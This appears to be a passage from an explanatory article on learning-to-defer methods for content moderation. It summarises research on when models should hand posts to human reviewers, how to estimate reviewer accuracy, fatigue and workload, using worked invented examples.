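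Consistency can matter in practice. When Mozannar and Sontag applied their own version of Madras and colleagues' loss to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the system almost never deferred unless the simulated reviewer was perfect on at least eight classes. The model had memorised the training photographs, so its loss on them approached zero and the reviewer always looked worse. A platform would underrate its reviewers in the same way if it compared them with the model on posts the model was trained on.

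### Why the model may specialise

A model trained by itself is fitted to every item, including those that will go to reviewers. A small model has limited capacity, and any used on those items is wasted. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of data. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the larger group. No straight line can separate that group's two classes, but one works well on the smaller group. A linear model trained on both groups fits neither well. If it learns to defer the larger group, it can fit the smaller one, and the whole system makes few mistakes.

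They then simulated 200 problems of this type. Joint training beat separate estimates by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1), but only with a modified loss that ignored the true labels of items the reviewer got right. With the standard loss, or with those labels at half weight, joint training did no better than separate estimates. The modified loss that produced this gain from specialisation lacks the consistency guarantee.

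Specialisation also makes the platform more dependent on its reviewers. Suppose that, in the same invented example, a specialised model improves from 70% to 80% on dialect posts and falls from 80% to 55% on replies that depend on the thread. With the replies deferred, the number of correct decisions rises from 263 to 273. If the reviewers are unavailable and the model has to decide everything, it gets 233 right, compared with 248 for the ordinary model. A platform whose review queue sometimes overflows may want to keep the ordinary model as a fallback.

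Joint training seems to help most when data is scarce. With 2,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10 and a simulated reviewer who knew five of the ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag's jointly trained system was 70.1% accurate, against 62.3% for a system that used separate estimates. But the joint system deferred 64% of the photographs and the other deferred 27%, so some of its advantage may have come from using the reviewer more. With all 50,000 training photographs, both systems deferred a little under 30% and the gap in accuracy shrank to less than one point.

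### Poor estimates of reviewer accuracy

A platform that wants to include the price of a review, or rank items by how much a reviewer would help, needs an estimate of *q* as well as a decision. One can be derived from the joint loss: at the optimum, *z*(defer) equals *q*/(1 + *q*), so *q* equals *z*(defer) / (1 − *z*(defer)). However, Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that training does not keep this estimate below 1. If the system puts 0.6 on "defer", for example, the estimate is 1.5, or a 150% chance that the reviewer is right.

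With a simulated reviewer who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the others, 39.4% of the test photographs produced estimates of the reviewer's accuracy above 1. Even with the estimates capped at 1, the gap between estimated and actual accuracy averaged 7.58 percentage points. The capped values are the most misleading, because an estimate of 1 means the reviewer is never wrong.

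Their repair replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each output. One question is whether the reviewer will be right, and the estimated probability always lies between 0 and 1. The new loss is also consistent. It reduced the average gap to 3.01 points, and in tests on hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions, the systems were about as accurate as those trained with the older loss, or more accurate. (The hate speech test used a simulated reviewer too.) Moderation often involves both scarce data and a very rare class, and Verma and Nalisnick caution that training separate questions may work less well under either condition.

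### Underfitting and post-hoc rules

A different fault appears when every review has a fixed cost *c*. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding this cost to the joint losses also rewards the model for putting some weight on every wrong label. If an item's true label is certain and the reviewer always gets it wrong, the best output for the true label exceeds that for any wrong label by 1/(1 + *kc*), where *k* is the number of labels. When *c* is 0.1, this margin is 0.83 with two labels and 0.09 with 100. With 100 labels, small errors in training are therefore enough to make the model choose a wrong one. In an experiment with 100 labels, raising the cost made the model less accurate even on its training data.

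This should be a minor problem for a platform that only removes or keeps posts. It is a bigger concern when a model has to choose among dozens of violation types, which may be necessary if the types differ in severity.

Narasimhan and colleagues solve this by training without the fixed cost and applying it afterwards. One version estimates the model's and the reviewer's chances of error, then defers when the model's exceeds the reviewer's by at least *c*. In the three-type example, the model is wrong about 20% of the thread-dependent replies and the reviewer about 5%, a difference of 0.15. The platform should therefore defer these replies when the review cost is 0.10 and stop if it rises to 0.20. It can make that change during a staff shortage without retraining, which makes this version attractive for moderation. Errors in the two estimates can lead to extra loss, but the researchers prove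 a limit on that loss that grows in proportion to the errors.

The other version freezes the model's predictions and trains only the deferral rule, so a platform could apply it to a model bought from someone else. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with one reviewer, 0-1 loss and no fixed penalty for deferring, this task reduces to ordinary yes-or-no classification on the items where only the model or only the reviewer is right, since it makes no difference who decides the rest.

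In the invented example, if the model and reviewer make mistakes independently, only 23 of the 100 thread-dependent replies help a platform learn when to defer: 19 that only the reviewer gets right and four that only the model gets right. The difference between 19 and four is the gain of 15 in the table. For spam, only about five comments in 100 help, so a platform learns very little about deferral by labelling more spam.

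### A hate speech experiment with simulated reviewers

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy depended on dialect. An existing language model estimated whether each tweet was in African-American English (AAE), and the simulated reviewer gave the correct label with one probability for AAE tweets and another for the rest. The researchers trained a small neural network on 60% of the tweets, used 10% for tuning and tested on 30%, and repeated this with five random splits.

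They also measured the share of inoffensive tweets that each system wrongly flagged, separately for AAE and other tweets. The figures in brackets are the gap between the two shares, in percentage points. "Separate estimates" means comparing a model's confidence with a separate prediction of whether the reviewer would be right.

| Reviewer's set accuracy (AAE / other) | Reviewer alone | Model alone | Joint training | Separate estimates |
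|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 89.8% (3) | 88.3% (23) | 93.4% (29) | 93.2% (45) |
| 75% / 90% | 84.3% (7) | 88.3% (23) | 92.9% (37) | 92.4% (41) |
| 90% / 75% | 80.4% (8) | 88.3% (23) | 90.4% (23) | 90.6% (15) |

Every combination was more accurate than the model or the reviewer alone. Joint training and separate estimates differed by at most half a point, about as much as results varied between splits, so the choice between them mattered little on this task.

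The combined system's gap is more troubling. With separate estimates, it was 45 points, almost twice the model's 23, while a reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups had a gap of three. Deferral may have corrected more mistakes in one group than in the other. In an invented example, a model wrongly flags 50 of 100 inoffensive AAE tweets and 30 of 100 other inoffensive tweets. If deferral corrects ten of the mistakes on AAE tweets and 25 of those on other tweets, both groups have fewer wrongful flags, but the gap grows from 20 points to 35. A platform therefore has to measure disparities in the whole system, since checking the model and the reviewers separately would not reveal them.

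The experiment didn't include a threshold based only on the model's confidence, so it cannot show how much a platform would gain by replacing one. Mozannar and Sontag made that comparison on chest X-rays, again with simulated reviewers. Systems that accounted for the reviewer's accuracy did better than a threshold, and separate estimates tied with the threshold only when the reviewer was equally accurate on every X-ray.

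Simulating the reviewer also makes the problem easier. Within each dialect, the simulated reviewer made mistakes at random, so a reviewer with 90% accuracy was still right about 90% of the tweets that were hardest for the model. Real reviewers probably struggle with many of the same sarcastic or ambiguous posts as the model. Another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments took the reviewer's answers from real people's labels of photographs. That reviewer was 95.2% accurate overall but only 91% to 93% accurate on the photographs that the systems deferred.

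The simulated reviewer was also weaker on a group of posts that a program had identified from their text, so the deferral system could learn the weakness from the text too. A real reviewer's weak spots may depend on things the system doesn't see, such as whether the reviewer knows a particular football club's songs. The experiment also treated the annotators' labels as correct, so a system that reproduced any mistakes they made, such as labeling harmless dialect as abuse, would have counted as accurate.

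### Buying advice and correcting answers

Ordinary learning to defer assumes that the reviewer sees a fixed set of information. A platform could instead pay for a translation, retrieve the whole thread or look up the user's history before the reviewer decides. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both the reviewer and the extra information before it has seen that information. The best policy chooses the combination with the lowest expected loss plus fees, which may include no extra information.

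Suppose each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and the model misjudges 25% of comments in some language, for an expected loss of 0.25 per comment (all figures are invented). Using a reviewer adds 0.05, and the reviewer misjudges 30% of these comments, for a total of 0.35, so the model should keep them. Giving the reviewer a translation adds another 0.05 but cuts their error rate to 8%, which lowers the total to 0.18. The platform should now defer, although neither the model nor the reviewer has changed.

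Multiplying one training loss for choosing the reviewer by another for choosing the advice can favor the wrong reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* gives an example in which one reviewer has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first reviewer without advice. But with one common type of training loss, the product gives that reviewer a worse score (0.60) than the other (0.40), because it counts the 0.90 option even though nobody would use it. The researchers' method avoids this problem. They tested it on a fact-checking dataset and on a task about acquiring sensitive information, so its value in moderation is unproven.

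Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, relax a different assumption, that the system must use the expert's answer unchanged. Their example is a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts become useful once the system subtracts the bias. The method learns such corrections while it learns whom to ask, and on four test streams it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the answers as given.

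The method corrects numerical predictions, not choices between labels. A moderation team could try something similar if its reviewers rate severity from 1 to 10 and one of them is consistently two points too harsh. But the correction would sometimes reverse a reviewer's decision. The reviewer would then be advising the system, and the platform could no longer say that a person had made the final decision.

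### When reviewer decisions are missing

All these methods need data that platforms rarely have. Each training item needs a reviewer's decision and a true label that is independent of that decision, or the reviewer will always appear to be right. Someone more reliable, such as a panel of senior moderators, has to check the reviewer's work. Selective labels make the shortage of data worse, because the platform has no record of how reviewers would have handled the items that the model decided alone.

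Mozannar and Sontag studied the case where few of the examples with true labels also have reviewer decisions. They had 50,000 photographs with only true labels and 5,000 that also had human decisions. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict whether a person would make a mistake, used its predictions to fill in the missing entries for the larger set, and then trained the deferral system on both sets. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for separate estimates and 95.2% for the human annotators alone. It deferred about 48% of the photographs, more than twice as many as the system with separate estimates, so it was more expensive to run.

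*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) extends the idea to a group of reviewers. One model learns to predict whether each of them will be right, so that what it learns about one can help with the others. On items without reviewer decisions, it treats its own confident predictions as labels and trains itself to repeat them on heavily altered versions of the same items. (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, cover the choice among several reviewers, and the next section takes up how they differ and how much work each can do.)

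Both methods fill in missing reviewer decisions but still need true labels for the items. They also depend on the reviewed items being representative of the rest. If a platform has only deferred posts that scored between 0.30 and 0.95, a model of reviewer accuracy has to extrapolate to a post that scores 0.02.

The platform can get evidence about such posts by sending a random sample of them to review. If it records each post's chance of selection, it can weight the results so that a post with a 1% chance counts 100 times. Weighting can't correct for posts that had no chance of selection. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues use this weighting when their training records contain only some of the possible advice, and they show that it can make estimates much noisier. With weights of 100, a few unusual posts could change the rule.

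A platform may not need many labels to start deferring comments. Suppose it samples 100 thread-dependent replies at random, has an ordinary reviewer decide each one and asks a panel for the true label. With the invented accuracies above and independent mistakes, it would expect the reviewer to be 15 points more accurate than the model, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points. That is enough to justify deferring this kind of comment. Showing that reviewers are one point worse than the model on spam would take about 2,000 comments, but choosing wrongly there would add only one error per 100 comments. Choosing between individual replies within the same category requires far more data, so methods for filling in missing decisions are most useful there.

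## Reviewers who differ, err and tire

To compare the model with a reviewer, a platform needs *q*, the reviewer's chance of deciding an item correctly. In the previous section, *q* varied with the item. It can also vary with the reviewer, how long they have been working and what else is in their queue. Measuring *q* requires someone to know the right answer.

### What counts as a correct decision

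*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) notes that an expert's reliability can only be assessed against a consistent source of truth. In moderation, that source is usually more reviewers. In an invented example, a platform takes the majority vote of three reviewers as the true label, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each reviewer agrees with the majority 84% of the time, partly because their own vote helps to form it. A model that is also right 80% of the time, but has no vote, agrees with the majority only 74% of the time. Deferring to a reviewer therefore appears to raise accuracy by ten percentage points, although the model and the reviewer are equally accurate.

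The platform can remove this bias by leaving a reviewer's own vote out of the label used to judge them. The resulting labels will still contain mistakes. If a random share *e* of them is wrong, someone who is right with probability *q* matches them with probability *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*. The measured gap between a reviewer and a model with accuracy *m* is then (*q* − *m*)(1 − 2*e*). With 10% of labels wrong, a true advantage of 15 points is measured as 12. The platform can still tell whether the reviewer or the model is more accurate, but it will defer a little too rarely if reviews are costly.

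Shared mistakes are worse because they can reverse the ranking of reviewer and model. Suppose a panel mislabels ten of 100 comments as abuse, all of them jokes in a dialect. An ordinary reviewer who makes the same ten mistakes and ten others is 80% accurate but matches the panel on 90 comments. A model that makes 15 mistakes at random is 85% accurate but matches the panel on only about 78. The platform would conclude that the reviewer is 12 points better than the model, when the reviewer is five points worse.

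For some comments, it is unclear whether any reviewer has made a mistake. If 60% of qualified reviewers would remove a comment and 40% would keep it, a reviewer chosen at random matches the majority 60% of the time. A model that has learned to predict the majority matches it every time, so learning to defer leaves the comment with the model. This is reasonable if the rules mean whatever most reviewers take them to mean, but much less so if the minority has noticed something the others missed, or if the platform wants a person to weigh borderline cases. If the platform recorded how reviewers split instead of a single label, it could at least find these comments and decide separately what to do with them.

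A reviewer's judgments can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites research in which people's judgments of abusive language shifted from one labelling session to the next.

### Choosing among several reviewers

In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) describe a system that can consult more than one reviewer about an item. For each item, the system gives the model and every reviewer a weight between 0 and 1. In moderation, it would add up the weights of everyone who votes to remove the item and remove it if the total exceeds 0.5. Suppose that, for a post written in dialect, the model has a weight of 0.2, a reviewer who speaks the dialect has 0.4 and another reviewer has 0.1. The post comes down only if both the model and the dialect speaker vote to remove it.

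Training adjusts the model and the weights together. Each update raises the weights of reviewers who flagged an item if it breaks the rules and lowers them if it is harmless. The researchers also give versions that limit how many reviewers see an item, charge a different fee for each reviewer or allow for missing decisions. Two further versions aim to improve error rates for every protected group.

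They first tested the method on an offensive-language dataset with simulated, biased reviewers. They then had crowdworkers label posts from the same dataset and recorded who gave each label, so that the system could learn each worker's strengths. On these labels, the method was more accurate than both the model alone and two existing methods for allocating tasks to crowdworkers. The fairness versions also reduced disparities between dialect groups. Real workers are a better test than simulated reviewers, but these workers were labelling posts for a dataset, so the experiment cannot show how they would behave if a model had deferred the posts to them.

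Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. With the invented review cost of 0.3, the two extra reviews cost 0.6 per item and prevent about 0.1 mistakes, so they are worthwhile only if an average mistake costs more than about 6. A panel might make sense for the possible threat in an earlier section, which has a missed-harm cost of 50, but not for ordinary comments with error costs of 1 and 4. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, a panel is worth even less.

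### Assignment when each reviewer has a limit

If one reviewer is best at everything, a rule that picks the best person for each item will send that reviewer the whole queue. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by planning the assignments for a batch of items together. The method was tested on bank fraud, but the steps would be much the same in moderation.

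They first train a classifier to estimate the probability that an item is fraudulent or, in moderation, breaks the rules. They then train a model to predict whether a given person will be right about a given item. This model takes the person's identity as an input and learns from the whole team's records, so it needs only one person's decision on each past item. That suits moderation, where usually only one reviewer has seen a post. Earlier methods for several reviewers generally assumed that every reviewer had labelled every training item.

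The two models fill in a table with a row for each item in the batch and a column for each decision-maker. An optimisation program then assigns each item to one decision-maker to maximise the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's daily limit. Only this step uses the limits, so the platform can change them when someone is ill without retraining either model.

In this invented example, each reviewer has time for one comment.

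| | Model right | Reviewer A right | Reviewer B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 60% | 90% | 85% |
| Comment 2 | 70% | 95% | 60% |

If the platform handles the comments in order, it sends the first to A, who is most likely to get it right. A then has no time for the second, so the platform leaves it to the model, the best remaining choice, for an expected 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60 correct decisions. If the platform plans both together, it sends the first comment to B and the second to A, for an expected 1.80.

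Because some errors are worse than others, Alves and colleagues weight each training item by how serious an error on it would be. The resulting estimates work well for choosing who should decide a single item. When items compete for the same reviewer, however, the program should also account for how serious an error on each item would be, and adding up the weighted estimates ignores this. If a wrongful removal has a weight of 1 and a missed harm a weight of 4, a comment with score *p* has an average weight of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 2.5 for a score of 0.5 and 1.15 for a score of 0.05. The same ten-point gain in the weighted estimate therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.25 on the first comment but only about 0.12 on the second. A platform using the method could correct for this by multiplying each estimate by the item's average weight before running the program.

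The experiments used a public dataset based on real bank-account applications. It contained one million artificial applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A screening model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and the screening model's score. The researchers tried two alert rates and three cost ratios, with 25 variations of each combination.

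In one of these six scenarios, a missed fraud counted as 1 error and a wrongful rejection as about 1/18. The weighted errors totaled 4.58 per 100 alerts with the classifier alone and 4.0 when alerts were randomly split between people and the classifier. An existing method, which sent each alert to whoever was most likely to be right and still had time, reduced the total to 3.63. Planning the assignments for the whole batch together reduced it to 3.40.

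The method of Alves and colleagues did significantly better than the existing one in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. The gains have two possible sources, because the new method both planned the batch and used a single model to learn about all the analysts, while the existing one did neither. The classifier had to take only about a tenth of the alerts, the same as each analyst. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about how to divide work among people, and less about how much work to give them.

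Assigning posts by skill can also make good reviewers look bad. Suppose one reviewer judges 95% of easy posts and 75% of hard ones correctly, while a colleague judges 92% and 60% correctly. If nine posts in ten are easy and the platform assigns them at random, their overall accuracy is 93% and 89%. If the better reviewer instead gets equal numbers of easy and hard posts while the colleague gets only easy ones, the better reviewer's overall accuracy falls to 85% and the colleague's rises to 92%. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every reviewer some randomly chosen posts and comparing reviewers on those. The platform could use the same posts to update its estimates of each reviewer's accuracy.

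Some platforms have to assign each comment as it arrives instead of collecting a batch first. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) study the case where each decision-maker should handle a fixed share of the work. They prove that the best rule takes each decision-maker's chance of being right, subtracts a penalty for using their time, and picks the highest result. Their system adjusts the penalty as it assigns work. Suppose a reviewer should receive 10% of comments and the model has no limit. With the setting the researchers used, each comment sent to the reviewer raises the reviewer's penalty by 0.45, and each comment sent to the model lowers it by 0.05 until it reaches zero. If the penalty starts at zero and the reviewer receives a comment, the reviewer has to be 45 percentage points more likely than the model to be right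 to receive the next one as well. After nine comments have gone to the model, the penalty is back to zero and any advantage is enough.

In one test, Wu and colleagues paired a human annotator with a model on noisy photographs, and their assignment rule led to fewer mistakes than random assignment with the same workloads. But the system received immediate feedback on whether each decision was right, which a moderation platform may never get.

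Dang and colleagues study a case in which reviewers come and go, their skills change, and the system only learns whether the decision-maker it chose was right. The system sometimes acts at random to learn about the alternatives. In a test with three simulated experts whose areas of knowledge changed during a stream of 100,000 news articles, the system mostly consulted experts on topics they knew. The random actions would be a problem in moderation because they include choosing a label at random as well as consulting a random expert. On the researchers' schedule, half of the first 400 decisions would involve a random choice of label or expert. A platform could avoid removing posts at random if it randomised only which posts it sends to review and who reviews them.

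### Fatigue and other changes over a shift

A reviewer's accuracy can change a lot within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. With a similar decline, content moderators would wrongly remove 28 of every 100 harmless items they saw, up from about 17.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a reviewer's accuracy depends on how many items they have reviewed in the session. Accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. If that curve covered a session of 200 items (an invented length), accuracy would peak after ten reviews, then fall to 85% after 75 and close to 70% after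 125. Items that the model handles don't tire the reviewer, and the count restarts with each new session.

Under this assumption, the platform cannot decide each item separately, because deferring one now makes the reviewer less accurate later. Suppose each review lowers a reviewer's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and 100 reviews remain. An extra review now causes about 0.1 more mistakes over the rest of the shift, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer is at least ten points more accurate than the model on that item. On the last item of the shift, it is worthwhile if the reviewer is more accurate by any amount. Zhang and colleagues train a system to make this trade-off by trial and error in simulated sessions. The system earns a reward for every correct decision and a penalty if it defers more or fewer items than a set range allows.

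They report that the system was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage on four image datasets, and that it worked with fatigue patterns that weren't in its training data. All the experts were simulated with the kind of curve the method assumes. A simulated expert's chance of error depended only on how many items they had reviewed, so difficult images were no harder to judge, or more tiring, than easy ones.

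Mou and colleagues let the reviewer's chance of being right depend on an item's position in a sequence, without assuming a particular curve. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each position. The other uses a recurrent neural network, a model that carries information forward from one item to the next. Its inputs include whether the reviewer's most recent checked decision was right.

They tested both versions on sequences of ten tweets, using the same 24,783 tweets as Mozannar and Sontag. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system with three kinds of simulated reviewer.

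| How the reviewer's accuracy changes | Ordinary learning to defer | With the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.48% |
| Improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

These gains are modest, and people don't tire like this over ten tweets. The researchers chose the curves so that the better decision-maker would change during each sequence, the situation their method is meant to handle. A test on photographs is more convincing. For each of three real annotators whose accuracy had changed while they worked, the researchers trained the system on simulated experts with the same pattern of accuracy, then tested it on the annotator's 200 actual answers. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

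Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of a session. In the simulated version of the photograph test, withholding all feedback about whether the expert was right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. This is encouraging for moderation, where such feedback is slow and incomplete. Feedback helped more when an expert's performance dropped unexpectedly, but even during a temporary drop of 15 points it added only 0.58 points for the annotator who benefited most.

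A system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer may not detect when they recover, because it no longer receives their decisions. The model also has to decide more of the items it handles badly, so a platform should check whether giving the reviewer a break would prevent more mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use detailed records of reviewers' accuracy to monitor them, and recommend using the records only for deferral.

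### How people respond to deferred items

Even a rested reviewer may decide an item differently if they know that a model has passed it to them. Learning to defer usually relies on decisions that people made without a model, on the assumption that they would make the same ones when working with one. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this assumption with real conservation data and found that people were significantly more accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted.

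One plausible explanation is that a model's prediction is least useful on the items it defers. Suppose a model is right on 90% of all items but only 60% of deferred ones. A reviewer who knows the model's overall record may trust its prediction on a deferred item far too much. A moderation team could tell reviewers why an item is in their queue and hide the model's score until they have decided.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a randomised experiment on deferral, which they call AI delegation. They analysed results from 196 people recruited through Prolific, each of whom sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories. One group was told that a model had deferred the photographs to them. A second group received deferred photographs without being told, and a third received a random selection.

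| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Confidence in own ability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred photographs, told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred photographs, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Deferral didn't necessarily make anyone better at the task, because the first two groups received photographs that suited people. The model deferred a photograph when it predicted that a person was more likely to judge it correctly than the model was. The model would have been right about only 60% of the deferred photographs, compared with 75.8% of the whole test set. Together, the model and the people who knew about the deferral reached 80.0% accuracy, which is complementary performance. These figures imply that the people's high accuracy applied to only about 17% of the photographs, the share that the model deferred.

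Hemmer and colleagues attribute the greater satisfaction, and part of the higher accuracy, to participants' increased confidence in their own ability. This effect may not carry over to moderation, where reviewers could become less confident and less satisfied if a platform sends them the posts that everyone finds hard.

Hemmer and colleagues found no detectable difference in results based on whether people knew about the deferral, which seems to conflict with the conservation study. The two studies used different tasks and different deferral rules, and the rule in the conservation study did not learn what people were good at. Neither group in the photograph experiment saw the model's prediction, so that experiment cannot show whether hiding predictions helps. A platform would have to test its own wording with its own reviewers.

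### A queue of only hard cases

Reviewers may do worse on deferred items than their ordinary record suggests because those items are harder. Suppose a reviewer gets 95% of easy posts and 70% of hard ones right. If one post in ten is hard, they are right 92.5% of the time. If deferral changes their queue so that four posts in five are hard, their accuracy falls to 75%, although they are just as good at each kind of post. A platform that used the 92.5% figure would defer posts on which the model is right 78% of the time. It would expect to gain about 14 correct decisions per 100 of these posts but would lose three.

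Estimating *q* separately for each kind of item, as learning to defer does, corrects for this change in the mix, but not for a reviewer judging the same post less accurately because of the posts they read before it. Hard posts may be more tiring than easy ones, so someone who has just read 50 ambiguous threats may judge the next one less accurately than they would have after spam and football jokes. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on how difficult the cases are, but their experiments don't include this effect.

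Reviewers may also change how hard they try. *Who Should Do What?* (2025) models a coordinator who assigns each task to an AI, to a person, or to an AI whose work a person reviews. The person would rather avoid effort and adjusts it to the AI's accuracy. The researchers look for a generalised Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice within the limits they share. They derive conditions under which adaptive assignment leads to stable cooperation, and support the approach with numerical experiments.

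A simpler invented example shows why effort matters. A reviewer checking a model's decisions gains 10 from catching a mistake and loses 0.5 in effort on each careful check, which catches 90% of mistakes. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a careful check gains 0.9 on average, so the reviewer checks carefully and 1% of the final decisions are wrong. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, a careful check gains only 0.18, so the reviewer stops checking and 2% of the final decisions are wrong, twice as many as with the worse model.

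The model is often wrong on posts in a deferral queue, so reviewers have more reason to read carefully. But careful reading may not help much with the hardest posts. If it raises the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 95% on an ordinary post, it is worth 3.5 to the same reviewer. If it raises the chance from 50% to 54% on a very ambiguous post, it is worth only 0.4, which is less than the effort it takes. The reviewer might then guess, and their records from an ordinary queue would not have predicted that.

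A change in the deferral rule can therefore change *q*, even if the reviewers and the posts stay the same. The platform should measure reviewers' accuracy on the queue that the new rule creates, for instance by also giving some deferred posts to a separate panel, and measure it again after any large change to the rule. It can also mix in random posts, as Alves and colleagues suggest, to see whether reviewers have become less accurate on ordinary material. Both checks take time that reviewers could spend on the queue.

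## Choosing what to review when capacity is fixed

Reviewers usually run out of time before they run out of items worth reviewing. Earlier sections compared the benefit of a review with a fixed cost *R*. When capacity is fixed, the real cost of reviewing one item is that another goes unreviewed, so the platform has to rank items against each other. Suppose for now that the whole batch is already waiting. (The next section adds arrivals and delays.)

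### Loss avoided per minute

Let *g* be the expected loss that a review avoids, which is the loss from the best automatic decision minus the loss from the reviewer's decision. With a perfect reviewer,

*g* = min[(1 − *p*)*W*, *pM*],

where *p* is the model score, *W* the cost of a wrongful removal and *M* the cost of a missed harm. Suppose each review takes *t* minutes and the reviewers have *T* minutes between them. The platform wants the set of items with the largest total *g* whose review times add up to no more than *T*.

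The platform should sort the items by *g*/*t*, the loss avoided per minute of review, and work down the list. If reviewers spend a minute on an item worth 0.1 per minute while one worth 0.8 goes unreviewed, moving that minute avoids another 0.7 of loss. The choice is best when no such move remains. Reviewers can't usefully review half an item, so a little time may be left over, but the total loss avoided is always within one item's *g* of the best possible.

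This invented example keeps the earlier error costs of 1 and 4 and a perfect reviewer.

| Kind of item | Number waiting | Score | Loss avoided per review | Minutes per review | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short comment | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Long post | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Long video | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.10 |

The model is much less certain about the videos than about the comments, and reviewing one video avoids more loss than reviewing one comment. But in the six minutes that a video takes, a reviewer could check all ten comments, avoid a loss of 4.0 instead of 0.6, and have a minute left.

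### The price of a review slot

With nine minutes available, reviewers can check the ten comments and two of the posts. An extra minute would go towards another post and avoid a loss of 0.4. This value of an extra minute is usually written λ. An item that takes *t* minutes is worth reviewing only if the review avoids a loss of more than λ*t*. A six-minute video would have to avoid more than 2.4, but it avoids only 0.6. With 21 minutes, reviewers could check every comment and post and one video, and λ would fall to 0.1. With 27 minutes they could check everything, and λ would be zero.

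This price, multiplied by review time, replaces *R* in the earlier threshold formulas. At 0.4 per minute, a half-minute comment has a review cost of 0.2, so the platform should defer comments that score between 0.05 and 0.80. A six-minute video has a review cost of 2.4. With these error costs, review is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.8, so at this price no video should go to a reviewer, whatever its score.

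Wages don't affect the ranking, because the platform has already paid for the shift. They matter when the platform decides how many reviewers to employ. If another minute of review avoids more loss than it costs in wages, the platform should hire more reviewers.

### Review efficiency

The ranking determines how much good a fixed number of reviews can do. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, define review efficiency as the share of reviewed items that the model would have got wrong. If the reviewer is perfect and a share α of items goes to review, then

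collaborative accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency.

An item ends up with the right decision if the model was right about it, or if the model was wrong and a reviewer corrected it. The share of items in the first group is the model's accuracy. The share in the second is the proportion of items reviewed multiplied by the proportion of reviewed items that the model got wrong.

As an invented example, suppose a model is right about 920 of 1,000 comments, and reviewers check 100, including 30 that the model got wrong. Collaborative accuracy is 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.95. If the platform had picked the 100 comments at random, about eight would have been errors and accuracy would have been 0.928.

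Now suppose the reviewer is right only 90% of the time. The model was right about 70 of the 100 reviewed comments and the reviewer is right about 90, so review gains 20 correct decisions instead of 30. Accuracy is then 0.94. The gain is smaller because the reviewer misses some of the model's errors and overturns some of its correct decisions. In general, the gain in accuracy is α times the difference between the reviewer's accuracy and the model's on the reviewed items. If the platform sent this reviewer 100 random comments, accuracy would fall to 0.918, because the model is right about 92% of them. The gain from reviewing a queue of hard cases also disappears if the reviewer's accuracy on them drops to 70%, the same as the model's.

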